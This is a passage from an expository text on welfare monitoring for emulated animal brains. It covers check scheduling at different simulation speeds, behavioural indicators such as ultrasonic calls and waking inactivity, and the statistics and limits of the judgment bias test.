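| 2 weeks | 20 minutes | 3.8 years |
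| 6 weeks (a long stress protocol) | 1 hour | 11.5 years |

At 1,000 times real speed, a mood can form and largely fade during the operator's lunch break. Two weeks of symptoms, the usual cut-off for diagnosing depression in people, pass in 20 minutes. Daily welfare checks are reasonable for a laboratory rat but far too infrequent here, because they would leave about 2.7 emulated years between checks. A gap from Friday evening to Monday morning would last about seven emulated years.

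### Scheduling checks

The interval between checks should therefore be a fixed amount of emulated time, short enough to catch a mood before it fades. Suppose an episode shifts mood by three times the smallest amount the test can detect. If the shift then decays exponentially, it remains detectable for ln 3, or about 1.1, time constants. With a time constant of three days, that is 3.3 days, and checks spaced further apart could miss the whole episode.

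Some moods do not fade, so the operators also need to decide how long they are willing to let one continue unnoticed. No test is perfect either. If a single check catches a low mood 70 percent of the time, three checks miss it about 3 percent of the time, assuming that their errors are independent. Together these give a rule:

check interval = (the shorter of the detectable period and the longest acceptable delay) ÷ number of checks needed

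With a detectable period of 3.3 days, an acceptable delay of two weeks and three checks, the interval is 1.1 days, or roughly one check per emulated day. Because nobody knows the real time constant, the operator should use the shortest plausible one. If the true value is longer, the operator will run some unnecessary checks. The assumption that the checks are independent is harder to defend. A test that cannot detect a certain kind of low mood will miss it every time, so using different kinds of checks helps more than repeating one.

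At 1,000 times real speed, the rule requires a check about every minute and a half, a pace no person could keep up. The emulation should pause automatically at the end of each interval and resume only after a person or program has read the result. If the reviewer falls asleep or the network fails, the emulation stays paused, so it never runs unchecked for longer than one interval.

Pausing for review slows the emulation. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each emulated day, the emulation averages about 126 times real speed during the reviewer's working hours, instead of 1,000. If a program screens every emulated day almost instantly and a person reviews every two weeks or whenever the program raises an alarm, the average is about 670. The second arrangement is more practical, but its safety depends on how well the program's measures track mood.

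The daily check must also be short and disturb the emulation as little as possible. A test that needs days of training won't fit between daily checks, and a treat or a fright at every check would become part of the emulation's experience. Recording ordinary behavior and internal activity avoids most of these problems, and the longer tests can run less often or on a copy restored from a saved state.

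### When the emulation is slow

Emulations of large brains may instead run too slowly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor can simulate an insect-scale nervous system, but researchers have approached human-brain scale only on large clusters and with simplified biophysics. For mammal-sized models, the main hardware limits are memory and how fast processors can exchange data. Adding the slow chemistry that moods probably need would increase the load.

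At one-tenth of real speed, a judgment bias test with ten emulated days of training and testing would take over three months. At one-hundredth, it would take almost three years. Frequent review is easy at these speeds. Even at the faster one, a daily check would happen every 2.4 emulated hours, and at the slower one, every 14 emulated minutes.

Most runs would be too short for us to learn anything about mood. A month of computing at one-hundredth of real speed covers about seven emulated hours. If the emulation shows no sign of a low mood, there may not have been enough time for one to develop. Brief distress could still occur, as could a low mood the animal already had when its brain was preserved.

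### What pausing does to a mood

A complete pause stops every variable in the model, so a low mood neither worsens nor recovers. An emulation paused in a poor state on Friday resumes in exactly that state on Monday. If feeling depends on a brain's activity, the emulation feels nothing in between. The operators can use the pause to think about what to do.

The pause has to include the simulated body and surroundings as well as the brain. If the body keeps running while the brain is paused, stress hormones may clear from the blood before the brain can respond to their decline. If the environment keeps running, the animal may resume and find that its food has suddenly vanished or its companion has suddenly moved across the cage. On the surprise theories, such a jump could itself lower mood.

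Unlike pausing the emulation, leaving it idle in an empty enclosure lets time pass for the animal. Its mood may drift toward neutral, or sink further if the emptiness is worse than it expected.

Recovery requires emulated time under good conditions. On the simple update rule with a three-day time constant, a low mood fades to 5 percent of its depth in nine emulated days. That takes 13 minutes at 1,000 times real speed but about two and a half years at one-hundredth, so the operators of a slow emulation have much more reason to prevent low mood. Good surprises should speed recovery. If they are as strong as the low mood is deep, mood reaches neutral in about two emulated days. The kind of surprise may matter, though. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, found that people's happiness responded to surprises that helped them learn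 which choice was likely to pay, but not to unexpected reward sizes that taught them nothing useful. If the same is true of an emulated rat, finding that a lever now works more often may improve its mood more than an occasional extra-large pellet.

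## Watching what an emulated animal does unprompted

Before running a formal test, an operator can watch the emulated animal, which disturbs it least. A few emulated weeks of watching also show how this individual normally behaves, which the operator needs to know to interpret later test scores. Living colonies are harder to watch. *Enhanced health evaluation in mice using continuous home-cage monitoring and machine learning* (Eswaraka, Gommet and colleagues, 2026) reports that technicians at Rutgers University spend four to eight seconds on each cage and look in by day, when the mice are often asleep in their nests. The operator of an emulation can record everything around the clock without the animal sensing it, but the animal can show only the behavior that its simulated body and cage allow.

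### Ultrasonic calls

Adult rats make two main kinds of call, both too high for people to hear. 22-kHz calls usually last over 300 milliseconds and stay near one pitch. *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats* lists predators, foot shocks, fights between males, drug withdrawal and isolation among their causes, and notes that anti-anxiety drugs can reduce these calls. 50-kHz calls last 10 to 150 milliseconds, often vary in pitch, and accompany play, mating, food and tickling.

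The best evidence that 50-kHz calls track how good something feels comes from *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion* (Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson, 2020). Sixteen rats dug for food in one material after 30 seconds of tickling and in another after a control procedure, and later chose between the two. On average they preferred the material paired with tickling, and the rats that called most during tickling preferred it most strongly (a correlation of 0.89). Some rats showed little preference and called little, so rats apparently differ in how much they like tickling. *Laughing Rats Are Optimistic* (Rygula, Pluta and Popik, 2012) had already linked tickling and these calls to more positive judgments of ambiguous cues.

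Both experiments concern a reaction to a brief event. To test for a lasting mood, we need to know how much a rat calls when nothing in particular is happening. In *Stable long-term individual differences in 50-kHz vocalization rate and call subtype prevalence*, Sundarakrishnan and Clarke (2022) recorded 24 rats in a familiar box on 12 days spread over 24. Some rats called far more than others, and the differences lasted, with call rates three months later correlating 0.71 with the earlier ones. Each rat therefore needs its own baseline, because a rate that is ordinary for one would be alarming in another. Only 0.3 percent of the calls in the first 24 days were 22-kHz calls, so their absence is weak evidence that a rat is well.

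Banjac, Elersič and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of amphetamine on ultrasonic vocalizations and locomotor activity*, found that without a stimulant, a rat strain used as a model of depression made fewer 50-kHz calls than ordinary rats (36 animals per group). This fits the idea that low mood reduces calling. But the strains differ genetically in many ways, so the comparison does not show that a rat would call less if its mood fell.

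Call counts can be a misleading guide to mood. Rats make flat 50-kHz calls during ordinary meals, as *Rats chirp with their mouth full* describes, so a rat that eats for longer may call more whatever its mood. Trills, which waver rapidly in pitch, seem a better sign of positive states, but *Rat 50 kHz Trill Calls* links them to expecting company. In *Male rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning* (Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues, 2024), rats that received ten foot shocks began to make long, flat calls at around 44 kHz, which made up 19.4 percent of all calls after the ninth shock. A program that sorted by pitch alone would count these as signs of pleasure. Classing calls above 32 kHz that lasted more than 150 milliseconds as the new type left only 0.2 percent of some 140,000 calls in the wrong group.

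Software now handles much of the counting. *A Reliable and Efficient Detection Pipeline for Rodent Ultrasonic Vocalizations* (2025) finds calls by their outlines on a spectrogram, a picture of pitch over time, without training a deep network. Finding calls is easier than interpreting them. Murata, Ikedo and colleagues (2026) report in *A Subtype of Ultrasonic Vocalizations during Palatable Food Consumption in Rats* that an existing program detected 439 of the 443 trills that people had identified. The team then trained a classifier to separate calls made before rats received chocolate from calls made afterward. It ranked a random "after" call above a random "before" call 78 percent of the time, against 51 percent for a version trained on shuffled data. Its accuracy of 83 percent is uninformative, because the shuffled version matched it. The classifier helped the team identify an arched 40-kHz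 call that rats made mostly while eating chocolate. A drug that blocks opioid receptors reduced these calls. Such a call might one day supplement facial reactions to taste as a sign of liking.

An emulated rat needs some way to call. A full solution would simulate its breathing, its larynx and the airflow that makes the sound. A simpler method would read the commands that the brain model sends to the breathing and throat muscles, and infer the call from those. This method should recover a call's length better than its pitch, which depends more on the anatomy of the larynx, and length distinguishes the 44-kHz calls from the pleasant ones. But it would leave the rat unable to hear itself or be heard, which matters because, according to *Distinct Profiles of 50 kHz Vocalizations Differentiate Between Social Versus Non-social Reward*, calls help rats to start and maintain play.

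### Play

Welfare scientists generally treat play as a sign that an animal is doing well, but the tickling studies mostly measure calls rather than play itself. Tickling imitates the rough-and-tumble play of young rats. *Rat tickling* describes a technique in which the experimenter touches the back of the rat's neck, then pins the rat and tickles its belly. *Refinement of tickling protocols to improve positive animal welfare in laboratory rats* compared sessions with no pins, one pin and four pins. All three produced more 50-kHz calls than a motionless hand did. Females called more when there was little or no pinning, while the number of pins made no difference to how much males called.

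An emulated rat can't play without a partner. If the partner is scripted and moves stiffly or never gives way, even a cheerful rat may not play with it. A second emulation would be a more convincing partner, but it might also have experiences, and if the pair stops playing, either one's mood could be the cause. A simulated tickling hand needs only touch and pressure, but tickling prompts the rat, so its response is no longer unprompted behavior. Rats play-fight mainly when they are young, so it is normal for an adult to play rarely.

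### Sleep, nests and grooming

Depressed people may sleep too much or too little. They also tend to enter REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, earlier in the night. The order and length of sleep stages, called sleep architecture, can therefore provide evidence of depression even when total sleep is normal.

Evidence from mice is coarser. MacLellan, Nazal and colleagues (2022), in *Waking inactivity as a welfare indicator in laboratory mice*, counted a mouse as asleep if it was still for three seconds with its eyes closed. During the dark hours, when mice are normally active, two of three strains slept more in ordinary bare cages than in large, well-furnished ones. The amounts were small. Mice of the common C57 strain were asleep in 1.7 percent of observations in the bare cages and 0.7 percent in the furnished ones. The study did not identify sleep stages, which would have required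 electrodes.

In an emulation, the operator can read sleep stages directly from the simulated brain activity, if the model can sleep. To sleep, it needs an internal clock, a pressure to sleep that builds while it is awake, and circuits that switch between sleep and waking. The lights in the cage must also follow emulated time. At 1,000 times real speed, a lamp left on for 12 hours of the operator's day would keep the animal in the light for about 500 of its own days.

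Cameras and sensors can now record grooming, among other behaviors, without disturbing a group of animals (Tremoleda, Brønstad and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges and expectations on the use of automated home cage monitoring*). But grooming and nest building are hard to interpret. A mouse that stops building a nest may be ill, in pain or just warm, and a stressed animal may groom more or less than usual. An emulated mouse would need nesting material that bends and holds its shape, a sense of temperature, and skin and fur that give it a reason to groom. Even a faithful emulation might have no reason to build a nest in a virtual cage with no drafts or cold nights.

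### Waking inactivity

Some laboratory mice spend long periods of their active hours lying still with their eyes open, ignoring their surroundings. Carole Fureix, Georgia Mason and their colleagues have studied this "inactive but awake" behavior as a possible sign of a depression-like state.

MacLellan and colleagues observed 90 female mice at five ages, checking each cage about every ten minutes for four hours a day. C57 mice were awake but inactive in 26.6 percent of observations in bare cages and 10 percent in well-furnished ones. Among mice in bare cages, the more inactive ones also floated more in the forced swim test. In earlier work, an antidepressant had reduced this waking inactivity. DBA mice, another strain, were rarely inactive in either cage, but they performed repetitive acts such as chewing the bars or somersaulting in 23.8 percent of observations in bare cages, against 1.3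 percent in furnished ones. An operator who watched only for inactivity would have missed the effect of bare cages on DBA mice.

A later experiment partly confirms this but also shows how easily the numbers change. Trevarthen, Davy and colleagues (2025), in *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice*, required 15 seconds of stillness instead of three, and found the behavior in 2.2 percent of observations in bare cages and 0.9 percent in furnished ones. This time DBA mice were the more inactive strain. After three weeks the team swapped some of the cages. Inactivity then rose more in mice that had lost their furnishings than in mice that had gained them, and the difference remained in the eighth week. However, neither group's change was statistically significant compared with mice whose housing had stayed the same. The experimenters also lifted mice in bare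 cages by the tail but used a tunnel for the others. Tail handling is the treatment Clarkson and colleagues used to lower the mood of mice.

Sickness, boredom, fear and ordinary rest can also keep a mouse still. MacLellan and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart by posture and expression. Counting only hunched stillness identified mice in bare cages better in one strain, but didn't consistently help in the others.

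### When the virtual cage is the problem

An empty virtual box is at least as bare as the cages in these experiments, and probably barer, because a living mouse in a plain cage still has bedding to dig in, things to smell, and neighbors to hear. An emulated mouse that lies still in an empty box may be in a low mood because of the box, or it may be in a normal mood with nothing to do. It may also be unable to sense what is there, if nobody modeled smell or whiskers.

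The operator can start to tell these apart by adding something new, such as a shelter. If the mouse explores it at once, the mouse can sense and move, and at least part of its stillness came from having nothing to explore. If the mouse ignores the shelter, the operator should check whether its sensory neurons respond to the shelter. Stillness that fades only over emulated weeks looks more like a mood, but Trevarthen and colleagues suggest the stillness may persist as a habit after the mood has improved.

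Whichever explanation is right, the first step should be to improve the cage. Living mice will push heavy weights to get out of bare cages and into better ones, which is good reason to think they dislike bare cages. The furnishings also have to work for the emulated animal. If a shelter looks right on the operator's screen but doesn't block light or hold warmth, it is only an obstacle to the animal.

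### Comparing an animal with itself

In the largest recent trial of automated monitoring, Eswaraka and colleagues analyzed records from 1,367 mouse cages at three sites, with sensors under each cage that registered movement. Every night a program compared several measures of each cage's activity with that cage's own baseline from the previous seven days, and raised an alarm if enough of them deviated. On its middle setting, the program flagged 80 to 91 percent of the cases that veterinary staff later confirmed, counting any alarm from six days before the case was reported through the day of the report.

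That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the same setting gave false alarms in 18 percent of evaluations at one site. If the nights were independent, a cage of healthy animals there would have triggered at least one false alarm in about 75 percent of seven-night periods. Successive nights are probably not independent, which would lower this number, but some of the early warnings must still be luck. Some members of the team also work for the company that makes the cages.

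A seven-day baseline is better for detecting sudden illness than gradual changes in mood. If an animal's activity falls by 1 percent a day, each day's activity is never more than about 4 percent below the previous week's average, but after a month the total drop is 26 percent. To track mood, the operator should also keep a fixed baseline from an early period under good conditions, leaving out the first day. *Real-time behavioral monitoring of C57BL/6J mice during reproductive cycle* excluded that day because newly moved mice were still settling in. A fixed baseline also goes out of date. *Home cage-based phenotyping in rodents* describes a colony whose activity fell between 5 and 14 months of age and then partly recovered, and also changed around each weekly cage cleaning.

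Suppose an operator records ten indicators in an emulated rat for 14 emulated days and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the normal range is the mean plus or minus 2.24 standard deviations. (The familiar 1.96 would apply if the operator knew the true mean and spread, but 14 days give only estimates.) Five of the ten might look like this, with invented numbers:

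| Indicator | Baseline mean (standard deviation) | Normal range | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-kHz calls per night | 400 (60) | 266 to 534 | 250, low |
| Bouts of play per night | 30 (6) | 17 to 43 | 20 |
| Sleep during active hours | 20% (3) | 13.3 to 26.7% | 25% |
| Awake but inactive | 5% (1) | 2.8 to 7.2% | 7.5%, high |
| Minutes spent grooming | 90 (12) | 63 to 117 | 80 |

Two indicators outside their ranges on the same day can be a false alarm. If ten independent indicators each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per day, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The chance of two or more is about 9 percent, so a contented rat would have such a day about every 12 days. If the emulation ran at 1,000 times real speed and paused whenever any indicator left its range, false alarms would stop it about every three and a half minutes.

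The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Testing each indicator at the 0.5 percent level lowers the daily chance of any false alarm to about 5 percent, but makes real changes easier to miss. If low mood shifted one indicator by two standard deviations, the looser threshold would detect it on about half of days and the stricter one on about a fifth (ignoring uncertainty in the baseline).

Requiring several indicators to deviate together is usually better, because a mood should affect many behaviors at once. Three or more of ten would do so by chance on only about 1 percent of days. This figure again assumes that the indicators are independent, but real ones are correlated. A rat that sleeps badly one night may call, play and groom less the next. Correlation lowers the chance that at least one indicator deviates to below 40 percent, but makes it more common for several to deviate together.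 The operator can avoid assuming independence by running the emulation for longer under good conditions and counting how often the chosen rule raises an alarm. Requiring the deviation to last two or three days also helps, since a mood should persist that long and the effects of a bad night usually won't.

None of these rules can detect a low mood that was there from the start, because it would be part of the baseline. The best safeguard is a record of how the original rat behaved before the scan, in a cage that the virtual cage closely copies. If that rat made 400 calls a night and its emulation has never made more than 150, the operator should investigate before treating 150 as its normal rate.

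## The judgment bias test

Changes in calling, play or sleep can alert an operator that something is wrong with an emulated animal, but they have many causes besides mood. A judgment bias test more narrowly measures whether the animal expects a good or a bad outcome when a signal could mean either. Anxious or depressed people are more likely than others to expect the bad outcome. If mood works as a prior expectation about what will happen, as Paul and Mendl propose, it should affect decisions most when the evidence is weak.

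### Training and testing

Harding, Paul and Mendl introduced the test in 2004. Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. The experimenter trains the animal with two tones of different pitch. After one of them, a response such as pressing a lever brings food. After the other, the animal has to do something different, such as leaving the lever alone, to avoid a burst of white noise.
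2. Training continues until the animal meets a criterion, for example the correct response on 70 percent of trials with each tone.
3. The experimenter keeps playing the trained tones but now and then plays one of intermediate pitch. Many studies use three of these ambiguous cues, one halfway between the trained tones and one closer to each.
4. The experimenter counts how often the animal responds to an ambiguous cue as it would to the good tone, or measures how quickly it does so.

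Fewer or slower responses of this kind count as "pessimistic", and more or faster ones as "optimistic". Both words describe only behavior. In experiments on mood, researchers usually apply the treatment after training, so it can't affect how well the animal learns the tones.

Jones, Neville and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing animal affect*, automated the test for rats. A rat starts each trial by putting its nose into a food trough, and a tone sounds. After the good tone, the rat has to keep its nose there for two seconds to earn a sugar pellet. After the bad tone, it has to pull out within two seconds to avoid a puff of air, which is unpleasant but not painful. The rats first learned to stay for the good tone, at first for a fiftieth of a second and eventually for two seconds, and then the team added the bad tone. To move on to testing, a rat had to respond correctly in at least 70 percent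 of the trials with each tone in two consecutive sessions. Of 40 rats, 36 qualified, after 23 sessions on average.

Each test session had 66 trials, but only six used the ambiguous tone. The trained tones were 2 kHz and 8 kHz, and the team chose 4 kHz as the midpoint because rats hear pitch on a roughly logarithmic scale. But rats trained to expect food at 2 kHz stayed for the 4 kHz tone much more often than those trained to expect it at 8 kHz (p = 0.000001), probably because 4 kHz sounded more like 2 kHz to them. Two rats in the same mood could therefore get very different scores just because they had learned to expect food at different tones.

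If an emulation includes hearing, its operator could check for this problem before testing by recording how the simulated auditory system responds to a range of tones. The operator could then choose a tone that evokes a response about equally different from the responses to the two trained tones. This is probably a better guide than a logarithmic scale, though later circuits might still treat the tone as closer to one of the trained tones.

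### How the animal decides

The decision in the trough task is easy to write down. Suppose a rat hears an ambiguous tone and puts the probability that it means food at q. If the rat stays, it gets a reward of value R with probability q, and a puff of air with cost P with probability 1 − q. If it leaves, it gets neither. Staying is the better choice when

q × R > (1 − q) × P, or equivalently q > P/(R + P).

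If the puff is as bad for the rat as the pellet is good, the rat should stay whenever food is more likely than not. If the puff is twice as bad, the rat should stay only when the chance of food is above 67 percent.

A low mood could change this decision in several ways. Suppose that for an ordinary rat R is 3 and P is 2, so the threshold is 0.4. The rat thinks the middle tone is equally likely to mean food or a puff. Staying is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so it stays. If the rat becomes gloomier and puts the chance of food at only 0.3, staying is worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, so it leaves. Suppose instead that its expectations stay the same but the puff bothers it twice as much. Staying is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4, which is also −0.5. If instead the rat comes to value food only a third as much, staying is again worth −0.5.

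The other ambiguous tones help a little. The table shows the value of staying at each of them, assuming the tone near the good one is three-to-one evidence for food and the tone near the bad one is three-to-one evidence against it. All the numbers are invented.

| Rat | Near the good tone | Middle tone | Near the bad tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.75 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| Expects food less often | 0.81 | −0.50 | −1.38 |
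| Minds the puff twice as much | 1.25 | −0.50 | −2.25 |
| Values food a third as much | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.25 |

A rat that followed the rule exactly would make the same choices in each of the last three rows, staying for the tone near the good one and leaving for the other two. Real rats are less exact, and they probably choose more consistently when the difference in value between staying and leaving is large. If so, valuing food less should change choices most for the tone near the good one, while minding the puff more should make the rat leave even more consistently for the tone near the bad one. Detecting these effects would take many trials, or a model that also uses reaction times.

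Computational analyses of the task suggest that expectations and sensitivity to rewards and punishers both contribute to differences in bias (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020, *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*). An operator who wants to detect any kind of low mood may not need to separate the two, since valuing food less is itself a form of anhedonia. But a full stomach also lowers R, and a sore nose raises P, without any change in mood.

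### Choosing the responses and the bad outcome

Most studies use a "go/no-go" version, in which the animal responds to the good cue, for example by approaching a bowl, and withholds that response for the bad cue. Animals learn this quickly. The drawback, as in the honeybee experiment, is that an animal looks pessimistic if it is inactive or did not notice the cue.

An "active choice" version avoids this problem by requiring a different action for each cue, such as pressing the left lever for one and the right lever for the other. The bumblebee experiment used this kind of design. Speed is harder to interpret here, because a fast press can be optimistic or pessimistic depending on the lever, so experimenters score only the proportion of each choice.

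Experimenters also have to decide what the bad cue predicts. If it predicts a foot shock nine times as bad as the food is good, the decision rule gives a threshold of 0.9. Nearly every animal will then avoid the middle cue whatever its mood, and an effect of mood can appear only at the cue nearest the good one.

If the bad cue means no food, an animal that responds to it only wastes a trip. Suppose the loss from a wasted trip is a tenth of the food's value. The threshold is then about 0.09, and animals may respond even to the trained bad cue.

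A third option is a smaller reward. The animal earns a large reward for responding correctly to one cue, a small reward for responding correctly to the other, and nothing for a wrong response. When it chooses the response that could earn the large reward, it risks losing the small one, so the value of the small reward replaces P in the formula. If the small reward is worth a third as much as the large one, the threshold is 0.25.

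The smaller-reward version with two active responses is probably the best choice for an emulation. It involves no punishment, so the worst outcome of a trial is a missed reward. The published results also give no reason to think it is less sensitive.

### Results from stress and better housing

Lagisz and colleagues combined 459 results from 71 studies on 22 species, leaving out drug studies. Each result compares animals in relatively good conditions with animals in relatively bad ones, such as furnished cages with plain cages, or ordinary housing with repeated stress. The effect size is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

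Animals in better conditions were on average slightly more optimistic, with a pooled effect of 0.20 (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37). This figure includes responses to the trained cues, which mood should affect little, so it probably understates the effect. With only the ambiguous cues, the estimate rose to 0.29, but its interval just included zero (−0.002 to 0.58). That analysis adjusted for how closely the species are related. A simpler analysis without that adjustment gave 0.26, with an interval that excluded zero (0.10 to 0.42).

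Lagisz and colleagues also report an effect of 0.61, which they obtained by using only the cue in each comparison with the largest effect in that comparison's overall direction. But picking the largest of several noisy results exaggerates the effect. Someone testing a single emulation has to choose the cue in advance, so an effect between 0.2 and 0.3 is more realistic.

The results also varied widely. About 76 percent of the variation came from something other than chance differences between samples. Most of that remained unexplained after the analysis accounted for species, study, experiment and cue position. Differences between versions of the test may explain some of it.

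| Version of the test | Number of results | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go | 389 | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.30) |
| Active choice | 70 | 0.43 (0.15 to 0.71) |
| Bad cue predicts no reward | 132 | 0.05 (−0.19 to 0.30) |
| Bad cue predicts punishment | 283 | 0.22 (0.04 to 0.40) |
| Bad cue predicts a smaller reward | 44 | 0.49 (0.14 to 0.84) |

Most smaller-reward studies also used active choice, so the rows for those two features overlap, and it is hard to say which feature helps. Effects were also larger in males (0.37) than in females (0.10), and for sounds (0.39) than for visual cues (0.07). When Lagisz and colleagues put sex, task, type of cue and type of bad outcome into one model, none was statistically significant, and together they explained about 7 percent of the variation.

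The timing of the treatment matters more for judging whether the test detects lasting mood. Some experimenters stressed or pleased the animals just before or during the test, which may have produced only a short emotion-like state. The pooled effect of these treatments was 0.24 (0.03 to 0.45). Treatments that lasted days or weeks had a pooled effect of 0.17, and the interval includes zero (−0.02 to 0.37). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the evidence that the test detects a lasting state is somewhat weaker than the overall figure suggests.

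A small effect could mean that the test is insensitive or that the treatments were too mild. Lagisz and colleagues classed treatments as better or worse mainly by what the original experimenters had expected. They conclude that the test is a valid measure of affective state, but their data support only the narrower claim that groups in better conditions tend to score slightly higher.

Only 17 of the 71 studies reported that the people running the trials did not know which animals had received which treatment, so experimenters' hopes could have affected some of the scores. Three checks for publication bias found no sign of it. The searches ended in March 2019. The studies cover species unevenly, with rats, sheep and pigs accounting for 192 of the 459 results and no study using fish. The estimates for goats, horses and quail were opposite to the expected direction, but they are so uncertain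 that they fit either no effect or a moderate effect in the expected direction.

Detecting small effects also requires large experiments. Lagisz and colleagues suggest at least 50 animals per group to detect an effect size of 0.4 with 80 percent power, but the usual formula for two separate groups gives about 100 per group. For an effect size of 0.2, it gives almost 400.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues were much smaller, and their results were unclear. In the first, each rat took four tests, each after 15 minutes of a different treatment: gentle handling, time in a furnished area, restraint, and isolation in an unfamiliar cage. Rats tended to stay in the trough more often after the two pleasant treatments, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). In the second, rats received either 16 sugar pellets or one in the 15 minutes before the test. Those that got 16 tended to stay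 more often (p = 0.053), but only 11 rats had completed the training.

In both experiments, the tendency was about the same at every tone, including the trained ones. A change in expectations should have appeared mainly at the ambiguous tones. Jones and colleagues suggest that the unpleasant treatments may have made the rats value the reward less.

### Results from drugs

Researchers can also use drugs to check the test, because people can report how a drug affects their mood. If a drug that relieves anxiety in people makes rats more optimistic, this supports the test's predictive validity. Neville and colleagues combined 557 results from 20 articles, covering 27 drugs and five species, mostly rats.

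The pooled effect was 0.24 (−0.05 to 0.53), close to the figure for stress and housing but not statistically significant. The results varied even more, and chance could not explain about 90 percent of the variation. Part of the reason was drugs that act mainly on the adrenergic system, which uses norepinephrine and epinephrine. The team had expected the antidepressant reboxetine and the anti-anxiety treatment clonidine to make animals more optimistic, but the drugs made them more pessimistic. When the team left out the adrenergic drugs, the pooled effect rose to 0.40 (0.06 to 0.74) and became significant.

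Neville and colleagues acknowledge that they made this decision after seeing the results. Their reasons are plausible. The experimenters gave single doses, which can produce a stress-like response, and both drugs can cause sedation. The animals also responded slowly to the trained good cue, as drowsy animals would. But Neville and colleagues could probably have found a plausible reason to leave out other drugs if those had given awkward results. The estimate of 0.24 is therefore the safer one.

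Drugs expected to worsen mood had larger effects than drugs expected to improve it, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. This is encouraging for detecting low mood. The difference might arise because the test itself is unpleasant, which would strengthen the effect of a drug that causes anxiety and weaken the effect of one that relieves it. Another possible explanation is that undrugged animals already respond almost as fast as they can, which leaves little room for a drug to speed them up.

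Larger differences in dose went with smaller effects, probably because high doses cause nausea, sleepiness or loss of appetite. Neville and colleagues also caution that even a consistent drug effect would not prove that the drug had changed the animal's affect, or that a change in affect had caused the bias. Outside animal research, the best support for the test is that people's scores on similar tasks correlate with how anxious or negative they say they feel.

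The largest effect often appears away from the middle cue, even though that cue should be the most ambiguous. In the drug studies that used several ambiguous cues, the effect was largest at the middle cue in only 1 of 14 cases, near the good cue in nine and near the bad cue in four. In the studies of stress and housing, it was largest at a cue other than the middle one 71 percent of the time. Both teams therefore recommend using several ambiguous cues. An operator who does this should decide beforehand how to combine the responses, because picking the cue with the most worrying result afterward would raise the number of false alarms.

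### Motivation, activity, training and temperament

The most common objection is that the test measures motivation. An animal that isn't hungry will do less for food and may look pessimistic. Researchers usually answer this by checking responses to the trained good cue. A loss of appetite should reduce those responses, while a change in expectations should hardly affect them, because the animal already knows what the cue means. In the analysis by Lagisz and colleagues, the effect was 0.06 at the good cue, compared with 0.30 at the ambiguous cue nearest the bad one.

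Normal responses to the good cue are some evidence against a loss of appetite, but they don't rule out a large one. In the invented example above, the rat that values food a third as much has a threshold of 0.67, so if it is 95 percent sure that the good tone means food, it will still stay for that tone every time. A better check is to measure directly how much the animal eats, or how hard it will work for the same food. In an emulation with a working model of hunger, the operator can also compare hunger signals between tests.

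General activity can also distort scores, usually by making a sluggish animal look pessimistic. In the trough task, however, a rat that is slow to pull its nose out looks optimistic, and an impatient one looks pessimistic. Active choice removes most of this problem. Jones and colleagues also measured how long each rat waited before starting the next trial, as a sign of its energy or interest. The waits did not differ between the pleasant and unpleasant treatments (p = 0.46), or between rats that had received many pellets and those that had received few (p = 0.75). A general slowing is therefore unlikely to explain the small differences in how often the rats stayed.

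Training rats takes a long time. Dogs can learn a version of the task in one session of an hour or two, but earlier automated versions for rats took 24 to 60 sessions. Jones and colleagues needed 23 in their first experiment and about 18 in the second. At five sessions a week, 23 sessions take about a month, or almost nine years for an emulation running at one-hundredth of real speed. The sessions total less than 12 hours, so running them one after another would shorten the wait to about seven weeks, but the emulated rat might become tired or full. The operator could instead train the emulation once and save its state, or start from the brain of an animal that learned the task before the scan.

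Long training also affects which animals get tested. Four of the 40 rats in the first experiment never completed training. If low mood makes an animal slower to learn or less willing to work for sugar, the animals in the worst state are the most likely to drop out, and the group's mood will look better than it was. If there is only one emulation and it drops out, the operator has no score and would have to find out whether the cause was mood, a fault in the model, or a task this animal would always have found difficult. Training may also change the mood the operator wants to measure, since it exposes the animal to weeks of rewards, mistakes and perhaps punishments.

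Finally, animals differ in temperament. A rat that has always been cautious may leave at the middle tone even when it is in a good mood. In a large experiment, random assignment spreads cautious animals across the groups, so they add noise but should not favor either group. Random assignment can't help with a single animal, so researchers usually compare the animal with its own earlier scores, which works only if those scores are stable.

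### From a group difference to one animal

Even a real difference between groups may reveal little about one animal. Suppose low mood shifts scores by half a standard deviation, which is more than the pooled results suggest, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. If we pick one animal in a low mood and one in a normal mood, the first will have the more pessimistic score only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if mood had no effect.

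To use the test as an alarm for low mood, the operator needs a cut-off. If 90 percent of animals in a normal mood pass at that cut-off (the test's specificity), the test catches only about 22 percent of animals in a low mood (its sensitivity).

Now suppose that before the test, the operator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the emulation is in a low mood. Out of 1,000 animals like it, 200 would be in a low mood and 800 in a normal mood. The test would flag about 43 of the 200 and 80 of the 800. A positive result therefore raises the probability of low mood from 20 percent to 35 percent (43 of 123), and a negative result lowers it only to 18 percent.

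| Effect size | Low moods caught | Chance of low mood after a positive result | Chance of low mood after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 44% | 16% |

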